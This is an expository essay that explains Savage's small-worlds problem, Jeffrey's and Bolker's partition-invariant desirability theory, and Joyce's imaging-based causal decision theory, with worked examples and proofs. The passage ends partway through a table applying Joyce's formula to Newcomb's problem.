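# James Joyce's partition-invariant causal decision theory and Savage's small-worlds problem

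## Savage's formula and the problem of small worlds

Decision theory studies how someone ought to choose when the results depend on facts they do not know. Its standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, the chooser lists the possibilities, multiplies the option's value under each one by the probability of that possibility, and adds the products. The rule does not specify how finely to divide the possibilities. "Rain" might be one item on the list, or it might be split into drizzle and downpour. In some versions of the theory, the sums depend on how the possibilities are divided, sometimes so much that the better option under one list is the worse option under another.

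The philosopher James Joyce has proposed a theory free of this dependence. It is a causal decision theory, meaning that it weighs an act by what the act would bring about rather than by what it indicates. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), Joyce complains that existing causal theories all suffer from "partition dependence". A partition is a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, such as rain and no rain. Joyce wants a partition-invariant formula, one that gives an act the same expected utility under every partition.

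The difficulty is older than causal decision theory. The statistician Leonard Savage encountered it in his 1954 theory of expected utility, the most influential such theory, and spent several pages trying to eliminate it.

### States, acts and consequences

Savage (1972), in the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), describes a decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and can involve money, health, the approval of friends or the will of God. An act is a function that assigns one consequence to each state.

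Savage's example is making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, possibly rotten, lies beside it. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl is the function that gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five ruined eggs if it is rotten. First breaking it into a saucer gives a six-egg omelet if it is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, with a saucer to wash either way.

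For the expected utility of an act A, Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, writes Savage's formula as

U(A) = Σ_S prob(S) u(A(S))

Here S runs over the states, which form a partition. The term prob(S) is how strongly the person believes that S is the true state, A(S) is the consequence of A in that state, and u assigns that consequence a utility, a number for how much the person values it.

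Savage starts from preferences between acts and does not assume that people have numerical probabilities and utilities in mind. He lays down seven postulates for these preferences, then proves a representation theorem that anyone whose preferences satisfy them ranks acts as the formula would, for some probability and some utility. In the chapter *Savage's Theory*, Joyce (1999) explains that Savage wanted the theorem to provide a reason to maximise expected utility that does not presuppose it.

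Two of Savage's postulates matter for what follows. P3 requires that if a person prefers one consequence to another, learning that some event has happened never reverses the preference. Someone who would rather win a prize if A happens than if B happens presumably thinks A more probable, and P4 requires that the choice between these bets stay the same when the prize changes. In Savage's theory, an observer infers a person's probabilities from the bets that person would take.

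### The grand decision

Nothing so far specifies how much detail a state must include. Someone interested in the only brown egg in a dozen could take the world to be that egg, which has two states, good and rotten, or the whole dozen, which has 4,096. "The brown egg is rotten" is a single state of the smaller world and a set of 2,048 states of the larger one. Savage gets a smaller world from a larger one by neglecting distinctions between states, never by leaving states out, and holds that using the larger world does no harm in principle.

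One option is to use what Savage calls the grand world, a description so detailed that act and state together settle everything the person cares about. The person then has only one decision to make, which is how to live from now on in every contingency.

Savage calls the demand to plan like that "utterly ridiculous". Nobody can meet it even for a picnic or a game of chess. People leave most decisions until they arise. In Savage's terms, they plan only within a small world, a coarser description that ignores some of the distinctions they care about. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reads the passage as a restriction on the whole theory. He says that Savage meant the theory only for worlds small enough that the agent can think through in advance every piece of information that might arrive, and that modern economists have ignored this restriction. That seems right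 about what people can do, but it does not follow that the formula gives the right answer once the world is small enough to handle. Savage devoted a separate section of his book to that question.

The section discusses the grand world "tongue in cheek", as a standard for judging smaller ones. In its example, Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. The usual analysis treats these as three sure enjoyments, although how each turns out depends on events Jones can't be sure of. The convertible is fragile, and its charms make up for that only if Jones gets to take a long vacation somewhere warm. An illness in the family would make Jones wish for the cash, while heavy inflation would make almost any durable object better to hold than dollars. Owning a convertible is therefore an act rather than a consequence in the strict sense, because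 its result depends on the state of the world.

Savage formalizes this observation. A small-world state is a set of grand-world states, and the small-world states together partition the grand world. A small-world consequence is a grand-world act. A small-world act assigns a grand-world act to each small-world state. An example is a lottery ticket that wins the sedan on some numbers and the convertible on others.

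### Microcosms and pseudo-microcosms

Reasoning inside a small world agrees with reasoning in the grand world when the small world is what Savage calls a true microcosm. A small world is a pseudo-microcosm if the person's preferences in it satisfy all seven of Savage's postulates. To be a true microcosm, it must also yield the same probabilities and utilities as the grand world.

The utilities turn out to be no trouble. Savage proves, and finds it somewhat surprising, that in any pseudo-microcosm the average grand-world value of a small-world consequence will serve as its utility. The probabilities are another matter. Take two small-world consequences, g and h, with h the better on average. Then the probability that the person's bets reveal for a small-world event B is

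Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g given B) / E(h − g)

where P is the person's real, grand-world probability and E is expected grand-world value. The fraction on the right measures how much the advantage of h over g grows or shrinks when B is true. If the advantage grows, bets on B become more attractive, and B looks more probable than the person thinks it is.

Savage illustrates the problem with a unit square. Each point is a grand-world state, and probability is spread evenly over the square. The small-world states are the vertical lines, and every prize is a multiple of the same positive function on the square. The small world is a pseudo-microcosm, but the revealed probability of a vertical strip depends on the function's values over the strip as well as on the strip's width. The revealed and real probabilities coincide only in special cases.

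### Umbrellas and cash

A simpler example, not taken from Savage or Joyce, makes the distortion easy to compute. Rain and dry weather each have probability 0.5. An umbrella is worth 3 in rain and 1 in dry weather, so 2 on average. A cash prize is worth 2.4 whatever the weather. Act F gives an umbrella if it rains and nothing otherwise. Act G gives the cash if it is dry and nothing otherwise. An agent who lists the consequences as "umbrella", "cash" and "nothing" assigns each a single value, respectively 2, 2.4 and 0.

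| Act | If it rains | If it is dry | Small-world value | Grand-world value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | umbrella | nothing | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| G | nothing | cash | 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2 | 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2 |

The ranking reverses because F delivers the umbrella only in the rain, when it is worth 3, but the small-world calculation values it at 2. That is the umbrella's correct average value, and the agent has made no mistake about the probability of rain.

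One might hope that the postulates would catch this. Suppose that umbrellas are the only prize on offer, and that the agent bets according to the grand-world values. An umbrella if it rains is worth 1.5, and an umbrella if it is dry is worth 0.5. Savage's formula for Q then gives a revealed probability of rain of 0.5 × 3/2, which is 3/4, although the agent thinks rain exactly as likely as not. No postulate objects. P3 holds because an umbrella beats nothing in either weather, and P4 holds automatically in a world with only two consequences. (The exception is P6, a structural condition that requires a supply of arbitrarily improbable events. No two-state world has one, but an endless series of coin tosses, added to the description of the weather, would provide it.)

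The false probability does no harm as long as all the bets are for umbrellas, because the error in the probability cancels the error in the value. The probability of 3/4 times the average value of 2 is 1.5, which is exactly what an umbrella in the rain contributes.

Adding cash bets makes the agent's preferences inconsistent. The agent is indifferent between winning the cash if it rains and winning it if it is dry, since each bet is worth 1.2, so these bets imply a probability of 1/2 for rain. But when the prize is an umbrella, the agent would rather bet on rain, which violates P4. The preferences also violate P3, because the agent prefers the cash (worth 2.4) to the umbrella (worth 2) as an outright gift but prefers the umbrella on learning that it is raining. An agent who never encountered a cash bet would not have discovered these violations, so consistent preferences are poor evidence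 that a small world is a true microcosm.

Savage replied to a case of this kind, in which someone going on a picnic chooses between a bathing suit and a tennis racket and reverses the choice on learning that the picnic will not be near water. The reversal appears to violate P3. Savage answers that the consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while everyone else swims, rather than possession of the suit or the racket. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, applies the same standard to umbrellas. "Umbrella" cannot be a consequence because it is not a state of the person, and neither can "umbrella in the rain" in a model that describes consequences without reference to states.

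The reply works, but Savage defends P3 only for an analysis "carried to its limit", and that limit is the grand world again. Detailed consequences also cause a problem for Savage's proof, which needs constant acts, or acts that produce the same consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, describe a traveller whose flight may be cancelled. The traveller can't arrive by plane at a given time if the flight is cancelled, yet the proof requires an act that delivers that consequence, or one exactly as good, even in that state. Such acts become stranger as the consequences become more detailed. Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts of unequal value are enough, provided that each act has only finitely many possible consequences, so this obstacle may be smaller than it looks. The problem of describing the consequences finely enough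 in the first place remains.

### Savage's test

Savage did find the exact condition that separates a true microcosm from a pseudo-microcosm. For any two small-world consequences f and f′, and any small-world event B with positive probability,

E(f − f′ given B) = E(f − f′)

In words, learning B must not change how much better one consequence is than the other. An umbrella is better than nothing by 3 in the rain and by 2 on average, so it fails this condition. Cash passes because it is better than nothing by 2.4 both in the rain and on average.

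There seems to be a shortcut for checking the condition. In a pseudo-microcosm, it is enough to check one pair of consequences with unequal average values, and a pair whose values are constant across the whole grand world passes automatically. But it is hard to know that anything's value is constant across the whole grand world. Cash was constant in the umbrella example by stipulation, whereas for Jones, inflation and illness could change its value. Savage concedes that nobody seems able to verify the condition without "taking the grand world much too seriously", and that the notion of a grand-world consequence has the same fault. He credits a conversation with Francesco Brambilla for making him accept that last point, which he did reluctantly.

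Savage called the chance of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm remote, though he treated the lack of a usable criterion as "ground for caution". In a lottery with numbered tickets in a drum, the number drawn ordinarily has no bearing on what a car is worth to the winner, so the condition holds. This reassurance is less convincing for fire insurance, which pays out in just those states where the policyholder has lost a house and needs the money more. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, goes further and treats every expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy between the decision at hand and a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. On his view, the analogy is sometimes a good one, but sometimes another argument is better.

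### Acts that change the odds

The weather does not depend on whether the agent picks F or G. Savage's formula needs this assumption, called act-state independence, because it weights each state by prob(S), which is the same for every act. When the assumption fails, the formula can give badly wrong results even if the consequences are fully described.

Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, describes Iverson, a player who dislikes practice. Iverson takes "I play well" and "I do not play well" as his states. In either state, he would rather not have practised. Not practising therefore has the higher expected utility whatever probabilities he assigns to the states, so he stays at home.

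Suppose that playing well has a utility of 10 and that practising reduces utility by 1. If p is the probability of playing well, the formula gives 10p − 1 for practising and 10p for not practising, so not practising comes out ahead by 1 whatever p is. But if practice raises the probability of playing well from 0.3 to 0.8, the expected utility is 8 − 1 = 7 with practice and 3 without it. The formula gets this case wrong because it uses the same p for both acts.

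Savage has a method that would solve Iverson's problem. When the omelet-maker does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, Savage advises including the answer in the state, which makes four states instead of two. Iverson could likewise adopt the states "I play well either way" (0.3), "I play well only if I practise" (0.5) and "I play badly either way" (0.2). These do not depend on what he does, and the formula now gives 7 for practising and 3 for not practising. However, this requires a finer partition, whose states are claims about what his practising would achieve. Stern notes that a decision theorist can either tell agents which partitions are safe in this way or find a formula that still works when states depend on acts. Decision theorists also disagree about whether the dependence that matters is causal or merely evidential.

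### Joyce's diagnosis

Joyce concludes that Savage's formula is guaranteed to give correct expected utilities only for grand-world decisions, in which the agent's act and the state together settle everything the agent cares about. This is consistent with Savage's theorem that the formula also gives correct expected utilities in a small world that is a true microcosm. An agent inside a small world cannot tell whether it is a microcosm, so the formula's correctness is not guaranteed there.

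Joyce thinks this disqualifies the formula for real choices, since people face only small-world decisions. As Stern summarises the argument of the 1999 book, limited agents seldom if ever have descriptions that are rich enough. Joyce therefore holds that partition invariance is not an "optional virtue" in a theory of expected utility. This conclusion also mattered for causal decision theory, which Joyce defends, because its proponents had tended to assume that some modified version of Savage's theory would serve as its foundation.

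An approximation is useful when we have some idea of the size of its error, and Savage's condition gives none without the grand world. In the umbrella example, neglecting a single distinction was enough to reverse the choice. A defender of Savage could answer that all applied theories rest on approximations, which would have some force if every formula had the same weakness. Joyce argues that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's formula does not have it. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, another chapter of the book, Joyce (1999) credits that formula with both a "neat solution" to the problem of small worlds and an account of how acts affect the probabilities of states.

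## Jeffrey's formula and why the partition does not matter

Savage's formula gave the wrong answer in the umbrella example because it assigned an umbrella the same value in every kind of weather. Richard Jeffrey's theory, set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), has no such fixed values. Jeffrey treats acts as propositions and preferences as preferences between items of news.

### Acts, states and outcomes as propositions

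A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it rains", "I get an umbrella" or "I choose F". One can think of it as the set of possible worlds where it is true. Jeffrey puts all propositions into one Boolean algebra, a collection that contains the negation of each member and the "and" and "or" of any two. The agent has a probability for each proposition and a desirability, written des, which measures how good it would be to learn that the proposition is true. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will.

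Whether something counts as a state or a consequence then depends on who is deciding. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) remarks that rain is a state for a farmer but a consequence for a shaman who can perform rain dances.

Jeffrey's theory also does without Savage's ultimate consequences. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, observes that someone on a "refreshing swim with friends" might get cramp, and that a swimmer with cramp might drown. How good the swim is depends on how likely those things are, and the same is true of anything one might put in its place. Jeffrey therefore needs no distinction between desirability and expected desirability, as Steele and Stefánsson explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*.

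The formula for the desirability of a proposition X, under a partition E_1, E_2 and so on, is

des(X) = Σ_i prob(E_i/X) des(X & E_i)

Here prob(E_i/X) is the probability of E_i given X, which equals prob(X & E_i)/prob(X). (Joyce mistakenly writes it as prob(X/E_i) in his 2000 paper.) The second factor is the desirability of X and E_i together. When X is an act, this is how good it would be to learn that one does X and that E_i is true.

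### The proof

Define the value of a proposition as its probability times its desirability:

v(X) = prob(X) des(X)

The one fact the proof needs is that v is additive, so that if two propositions cannot both be true, the value of "one or the other" is the sum of their values. Now take any partition and start from the right-hand side of Jeffrey's formula, leaving out any E_i that has no chance of being true together with X:

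Σ_i prob(E_i/X) des(X & E_i)

Write out both factors using the definitions of conditional probability and of v:

= Σ_i [prob(X & E_i)/prob(X)] × [v(X & E_i)/prob(X & E_i)]

The probability of X & E_i cancels:

= Σ_i v(X & E_i)/prob(X)

Exactly one E_i is true, so the propositions X & E_i divide X up without overlap. By additivity, their values sum to the value of X:

= v(X)/prob(X) = des(X)

The partition has dropped out, so every partition gives the same total.

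Additivity is easy to see if the algebra has atoms, which are propositions that cannot be divided further. The value of X is then the sum of prob × des over the atoms that make X true. Joyce writes the formula as a sum over atoms, in what he calls a highly simplified model. The theory rests on a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, which concerns algebras without atoms. In these algebras, any proposition can be divided further, at least by how some coin would land, and v is a signed measure, which is like a probability except that it can be negative and need not add up to 1. The proof above still holds because it doesn't rely on atoms.

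### Umbrellas and practice again

Act F gives an umbrella if it rains and nothing otherwise. Suppose rain is either heavy or light, each with probability 0.25, and an umbrella is worth 5 in heavy rain and 1 in light rain. Its average value in rain is still 3.

| Partition | Calculation for F | des(F) |
|---|---|---|
| rain; dry | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 | 1.5 |
| heavy rain; light rain; dry | 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 | 1.5 |
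| heavy rain; anything else | 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1/3 | 1.5 |
| umbrella; no umbrella | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 | 1.5 |

The third row uses an odd partition, in which "anything else" combines light rain with dry weather. The desirability of F in that cell is (0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0)/0.75, or 1/3, and the total is unchanged. The last row divides the possibilities by prize, as the agent in the small world did. That agent valued the umbrella at 2, its average over all weather. Jeffrey's formula uses the desirability of getting an umbrella *and having chosen F*, which is 3, because F gives an umbrella only in the rain. Act G, which pays cash in dry weather, scores 1.2 as before, so F scores higher than G under every partition.

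One could also get 1.5 by keeping Savage's states and letting the value of an umbrella vary with the weather. Bradley notes that Jeffrey's theory reduces to a state-dependent theory of this kind when the states are independent of the acts. Savage could not do this because he needed values to stay fixed across states so that he could infer probabilities from bets.

The states need not be independent of the acts either. Return to Iverson, who dislikes practice, and make practice a little more effective than before, so that his chance of playing well is 0.9 with it and 0.3 without. Playing well is worth 10 and practising costs 1. Then

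des(practise) = 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8

des(don't practise) = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3

Jeffrey's formula uses a separate probability of playing well given each act, so Iverson can use the two states he first thought of and doesn't need to look for finer ones unaffected by his practising.

Bradley points out that health insurance raises both difficulties. Money may be worth more to someone who is ill, and a person with insurance may take less care to stay well. To apply Savage's formula, the buyer would have to describe the outcomes finely enough to fix what money is worth in each, and find states of health that the purchase does not affect. Bradley wants a decision theory to be "representation tolerant", meaning that people can apply it to whatever description of a problem they find useful. He prefers Jeffrey's framework largely for this reason.

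However, conditional probabilities of this kind require the agent to have probabilities for her own acts while she is still deciding among them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi thought such probabilities made no sense, and Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that deliberation often needs them. Conditional probabilities also measure evidence rather than influence. Because the two differ in Newcomb's problem, Joyce does not accept Jeffrey's formula as a rule of choice.

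### What Bolker proved

Like Savage, Jeffrey wanted to start from preferences alone. In 1966 Bolker proved the theorem this required, and he interpreted it for philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). Suppose someone ranks all the propositions in a suitable atomless algebra except the impossible one. If the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfies two further axioms, then there is a probability and a desirability, related by Jeffrey's formula, that reproduce it.

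One of the two axioms, averaging, requires "A or B" to fall between A and B in the ranking when the two are incompatible. This is hard to dispute, since "A or B" can come true only through one of them. The other, impartiality, concerns a test for equal probability. Take two incompatible propositions A and B that the agent likes equally, and a third, C, that is incompatible with both and that she likes more. If "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C", then A and B must dilute C to the same degree, so they are equally probable. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whatever C is.

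Impartiality is less compelling as a principle of rational preference. Jeffrey's defence, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins "The axiom is there because we need it". Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a set of notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate and calls it a thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles. Broome judges it no worse than Savage's P4, which plays the same role and is just as hard to motivate without already believing in expected utility, and that comparison seems fair.

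Bolker's theorem has a clear advantage over Savage's because it does not require people to rank impossible acts, such as arriving by plane when the flight is cancelled. Jeffrey's agent combines propositions only with "and", "or" and "not", and can leave out whatever she considers impossible. The LessWrong post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends the framework partly on this ground. A commenter objects that Jeffrey's agent has to supply something much more structured and theory-laden than a list of acts. Another suggests skipping Bolker's theorem and adopting Jeffrey's rule for desirability as an axiom. That would be enough for partition invariance, but it would not justify the rule in terms of preference.

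### Preferences that fit more than one set of beliefs

Savage's theorem yields a single probability function. Bolker's usually does not. Set the scale so that a proposition certain to be true, which is no news at all, has desirability 0. If prob and des reproduce a person's ranking, then so do

prob_c(X) = prob(X) (1 + c des(X))

des_c(X) = des(X) (1 + c)/(1 + c des(X))

for any number c that keeps 1 + c des(X) positive for every X.

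For example, suppose Ana thinks she has an even chance of getting a job. Getting it has desirability 1 and not getting it has desirability −1. With c = 0.5, the probability of getting the job becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and its desirability stays at 1. The probability of not getting it becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and its desirability falls to −3. The average is 0 in both cases. Provided nothing in the algebra has a desirability of −2 or lower, the two descriptions agree on all of Ana's preferences. So her preferences can't settle whether she is unsure of getting the job and moderately afraid of missing it, or fairly confident and very afraid.

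This looseness does not affect partition invariance, because each pair of functions satisfies Jeffrey's formula. But an observer cannot determine Ana's beliefs from her preferences. Broome, following Bolker and Jeffrey, attributes this to the narrower range of preferences that Jeffrey's theory uses. Savage's theory uses preferences among gambles that attach any prize to any event, including gambles in which a coin toss determines the weather, even if nothing could make that happen. In Jeffrey's theory, propositions keep their own probabilities when they combine, so there are fewer preferences from which to infer Ana's beliefs.

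The exception is an agent whose desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, for whom only c = 0 is allowed. Joyce thinks no one should have such preferences because of the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble on ever larger and less likely prizes has infinite expected utility. Broome answers that to build the gamble, one must assign chosen probabilities to the prizes, which Jeffrey's theory does not permit. Even if Broome is right, most people's preferences are probably not unlimited in both directions, so other values of c are still allowed for them.

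### Joyce's remedy

If preferences don't settle what someone believes, they can't guarantee that those beliefs obey the laws of probability either. Joyce reports a proof that an agent with bounded preferences can satisfy all of Jeffrey's requirements on preference and hold every belief her preferences commit her to, even though no probability function fits her comparisons of likelihood. This is possible because her preferences leave open the relative likelihood of some pairs of propositions.

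Joyce rejects the possible reply that a rational person has no beliefs beyond those her preferences reveal, which he considers a relic of behaviourism. On that view, people's ability to compare likelihoods would depend on how strongly they want things, but a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely.

Joyce's remedy is to impose axioms directly on belief. Alongside the preference ranking, he gives the agent a confidence ranking, which orders propositions by how likely she considers them. It must satisfy Bruno de Finetti's axioms for comparative probability. One of them requires that if X is at least as likely as Y, adding the same incompatible alternative to both leaves that order unchanged. Joyce adds a continuity axiom from the mathematician C. Villegas and two conditions linking confidence to preference. The more important condition applies when X is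 at least as good as Y, but "X or Z" is worse than "Y or Z" for some Z that is better than both and incompatible with both. Since X is no worse than Y, "X or Z" can be worse only because X is more probable, so the agent should be more confident of X than of Y.

Result 2 of the paper is that, given these axioms and Bolker's, exactly one probability function fits both rankings, together with a desirability that satisfies Jeffrey's formula. For example, if Ana is as confident that she will get the job as that she won't, the 0.75 description is ruled out. In general, knowing the probability of one proposition is enough to fix c, provided that proposition isn't neutral news.

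The remedy gives up Savage's and others' hope of deriving the laws of probability from preference. Joyce thinks little is lost, since he believes Savage never achieved this. To extract a unique probability, Savage needs, for any two events X and Y, a pair of prospects exactly equal in value, one paying off on X and the other on Y. His constant acts guarantee such pairs, but Joyce calls the procedure "mostly smoke and mirrors", because when X is wonderful and Y is terrible there may be no believable prospects that match.

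Gaifman and Liu later proved that two constant acts are enough. This weakens the complaint only somewhat, because a unique probability can still be wrong. The agent who bet only for umbrellas also revealed a unique probability of rain, but it was incorrect.

### Where the coarse values come from

The proof of partition invariance relies on defining the desirability of "F and rain" as the average of the desirabilities of "F and heavy rain" and "F and light rain". But an agent's own estimates may not fit this definition. Suppose she thinks vaguely of drizzle and puts "F and rain" at 2 when the average of her finer values is 3. She calculates 0.5 × 2 = 1, and chooses G at 1.2. Had she split the rain into heavy and light, she would have got 1.5 and chosen F. An agent who can't describe a decision in full may well misjudge such averages, so Joyce may have moved the small-worlds problem from the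 formula into its inputs.

Some of it has moved there. But Savage's formula ranked F and G wrongly even though the agent's inputs were correct, whereas Jeffrey's formula always gives a correct result when its coarse inputs are correct. Probability works the same way. The probability of rain has to equal the probability of heavy rain plus that of light rain, and people sometimes get it wrong, but nobody concludes that they must list every possible rainstorm before they can estimate the probability of rain.

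This suggests the best reply on Joyce's behalf, which is that coarse desirabilities are attitudes people already have. Jones has some idea of how good it would be to own a convertible, without having worked it out from complete descriptions of every future that includes one. An atomless algebra has no complete descriptions, so Jeffrey's formula can only be a consistency condition linking judgements at different levels of detail. The agent also doesn't need judgements at every level. Joyce holds that the structural axioms of Bolker's theorem are reasonable as "extendibility conditions", which require only that the agent's existing opinions could be part of a complete and consistent set.

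The reply removes the demand for impossible calculations, but it does not make coarse judgements accurate. Defenders of the framework accept that framing still matters in practice. Bradley warns that someone who leaves the weather out of a decision about umbrellas may fail to consider the chance of rain, while someone who tries to include everything will run out of time. People's actual evaluations can also depend on the partition. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) cites the economists David Ahn and Haluk Ergin's account of "partition-dependent expected utility".

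London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, ask when a limited agent should stop to think in more detail. Their agent begins with coarse acts and values in Jeffrey's framework, and can split an act into more specific versions whose values she does not yet know. They assume a reflection principle, under which her present value for an act equals the value she expects it to have after further thought. This rules out errors she could predict, but it is an extra assumption that does not follow from Jeffrey's formula. The agent who valued "F and rain" at 2 could satisfy the principle by expecting further thought to confirm her figure on average, and still be wrong.

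Given the principle, London and Mohseni prove that splitting the act she currently likes best has positive expected value, as long as she thinks its versions might differ in value. Suppose an act worth 3 turns out to have two equally likely versions, one worth 5 and the other worth 1. The average is still 3, as partition invariance requires, but she can now choose the version worth 5. This works only for distinctions she controls. Splitting rain into heavy and light gives her no new option, because she can't choose the weather. If each split has a fixed cost and the expected gains shrink towards zero, she should stop once the next expected gain is less than the cost, which happens after finitely many splits.

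## Joyce's causal version

Jeffrey's formula is partition invariant, but it measures an act's news value, and an act can indicate a good outcome without helping to cause it. The usual example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

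These numbers are illustrative, not Joyce's. The predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. She thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, and she values money in proportion to the amount. There are four possible worlds.

| World | Choice | Prediction | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | one box | one box | 0.45 | $1,000,000 |
| w2 | one box | two boxes | 0.05 | $0 |
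| w3 | two boxes | one box | 0.05 | $1,001,000 |
| w4 | two boxes | two boxes | 0.45 | $1,000 |

Jeffrey's formula gives

des(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

des(two boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box. But the million is already either in the opaque box or not, and the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes in either case. Joyce (1999) favors taking both in the chapter *Causal Decision Theory*. He holds that rational agents act to bring about good results, even when doing so "might betoken bad news".

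The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. With these numbers, they average $900,000, while those who take both average $101,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Ellery Eells argued that Jeffrey's theory recommends taking both boxes after all, because an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence her choice could give her about the prediction. That may be true of some agents, but many people don't know their own beliefs and desires that well.

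Joyce rejects Jeffrey's rule of choice but keeps his account of value. In the chapter on Jeffrey, Joyce says the error lies in "the epistemic standpoint from which decision makers should evaluate their acts". The agent should still average the values of the ways an act might turn out, but weighted by different probabilities.

### Imaging

Joyce wants the probabilities of what would happen if the agent were to act, and he obtains them by imaging, a method from David Lewis. Imaging on an act A moves the probability of each world where the agent does not do A to the nearest world where she does. Worlds where she does A keep their own probability. The result is a new probability function, prob^A.

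In *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles*, Blackwell (2023) quotes an example from Joyce that shows how this works. A man in a seedy neighbourhood offers to "protect" a parked car for $10. Drivers who refuse to pay come back to a smashed windscreen, which costs $400 to replace. We also assume that the driver is 90 per cent sure the man is serious, and is equally likely to pay or refuse whether or not the man is serious.

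The world where he is serious, she pays and the windscreen survives has probability 0.45. In the nearest world where she refuses, he is still serious and so smashes the windscreen. Imaging on refusal moves the 0.45 to that world, bringing the probability of a smashed windscreen to 0.9. Refusing is worth −$360 and paying −$10. Imaging therefore takes into account what an act would change. Conditional probability gives the same answer here, since whether she pays is no evidence of whether he is serious.

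In *Supposition and Choice*, Collins (1996) compares probability to mud spread over a table on which each point is a possible world. Conditioning on A wipes away the mud outside the region where A is true. Imaging instead slides that mud to the closest points inside the region.

Sometimes no single world is nearest. Schwarz (2018), in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, discusses a coin that stayed in someone's pocket. It could have landed heads or tails if tossed, and no fact about the actual world determines which. This is a problem for an earlier causal formula of Allan Gibbard and William Harper, which uses the probability of the conditional "if A were done, E would be true". If neither "it would land heads" nor "it would land tails" is true, the probabilities of the two conditionals don't add up to 1. Peter Gärdenfors generalised imaging to cover such cases by spreading a world's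 probability over several nearest worlds.

Joyce suggested equal shares in his book, but withdrew the suggestion in *Causal reasoning and backtracking* (2009) ("I wish I had those lines back") and made the shares proportional to the probabilities the worlds already had. Suppose the coin favours heads by three to one, so that the agent gives 0.06 to a toss landing heads, 0.02 to a toss landing tails and 0.92 to no toss. With equal shares, the probability of heads if someone were to toss the coin is 0.06 + 0.46 = 0.52. With proportional shares, it is 0.06 + 0.69 = 0.75, which matches the coin's bias.

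### The formula and its proof

For any partition into cells E, Joyce sets

U(A) = Σ_E prob^A(E) U(A & E)

U(A & E) = Σ_w prob^A(w/E) des(w)

where w runs over possible worlds. The second line tells the agent to image on A first, and then to condition the result on E.

To prove invariance, note that prob^A(w/E) equals prob^A(w)/prob^A(E) for worlds in E and 0 for all others. Substitute this into the first line, leaving out cells whose imaged probability is zero:

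U(A) = Σ_E prob^A(E) Σ_{w in E} [prob^A(w)/prob^A(E)] des(w)

The factor prob^A(E) cancels, as its counterpart did in the proof for Jeffrey's formula. Each world belongs to exactly one cell, so

U(A) = Σ_w prob^A(w) des(w)

and the partition has gone.

Joyce says that only this definition of U(A & E) makes the first line invariant. A short argument supports him, at least when there are finitely many worlds. Call prob^A(E) U(A & E) the contribution of cell E. Merging two cells leaves the total unchanged only if the merged cell's contribution is the sum of their contributions. By repeated splitting, each cell's contribution must then be the sum of the contributions of its worlds. A world where the agent does A specifies every detail, so its value is des(w). Dividing the cell's contribution by prob^A(E) gives Joyce's definition.

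U(A & E) need not equal des(A & E), Jeffrey's desirability of "A and E". Jeffrey's quantity weights the worlds in which A and E are both true by the agent's ordinary probabilities, which still reflect whatever her choosing A would indicate. Joyce's quantity uses the imaged probabilities instead. The two quantities are equal when A and E are both true in only one world, but can differ widely when there is more than one such world.

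### Three ways to divide Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem the nearest worlds must keep the contents of the opaque box, since the agent's choice can't change them. Imaging on one box moves the probability of w3 to w1 and that of w4 to w2, leaving 0.5 on each. Imaging on two boxes likewise leaves 0.5 on w3 and 0.5 on w4. Joyce's formula then gives these results:

| Partition | One box | Two boxes |
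|---|---|---|
| predicted one; predicted two | 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000 | 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000 |
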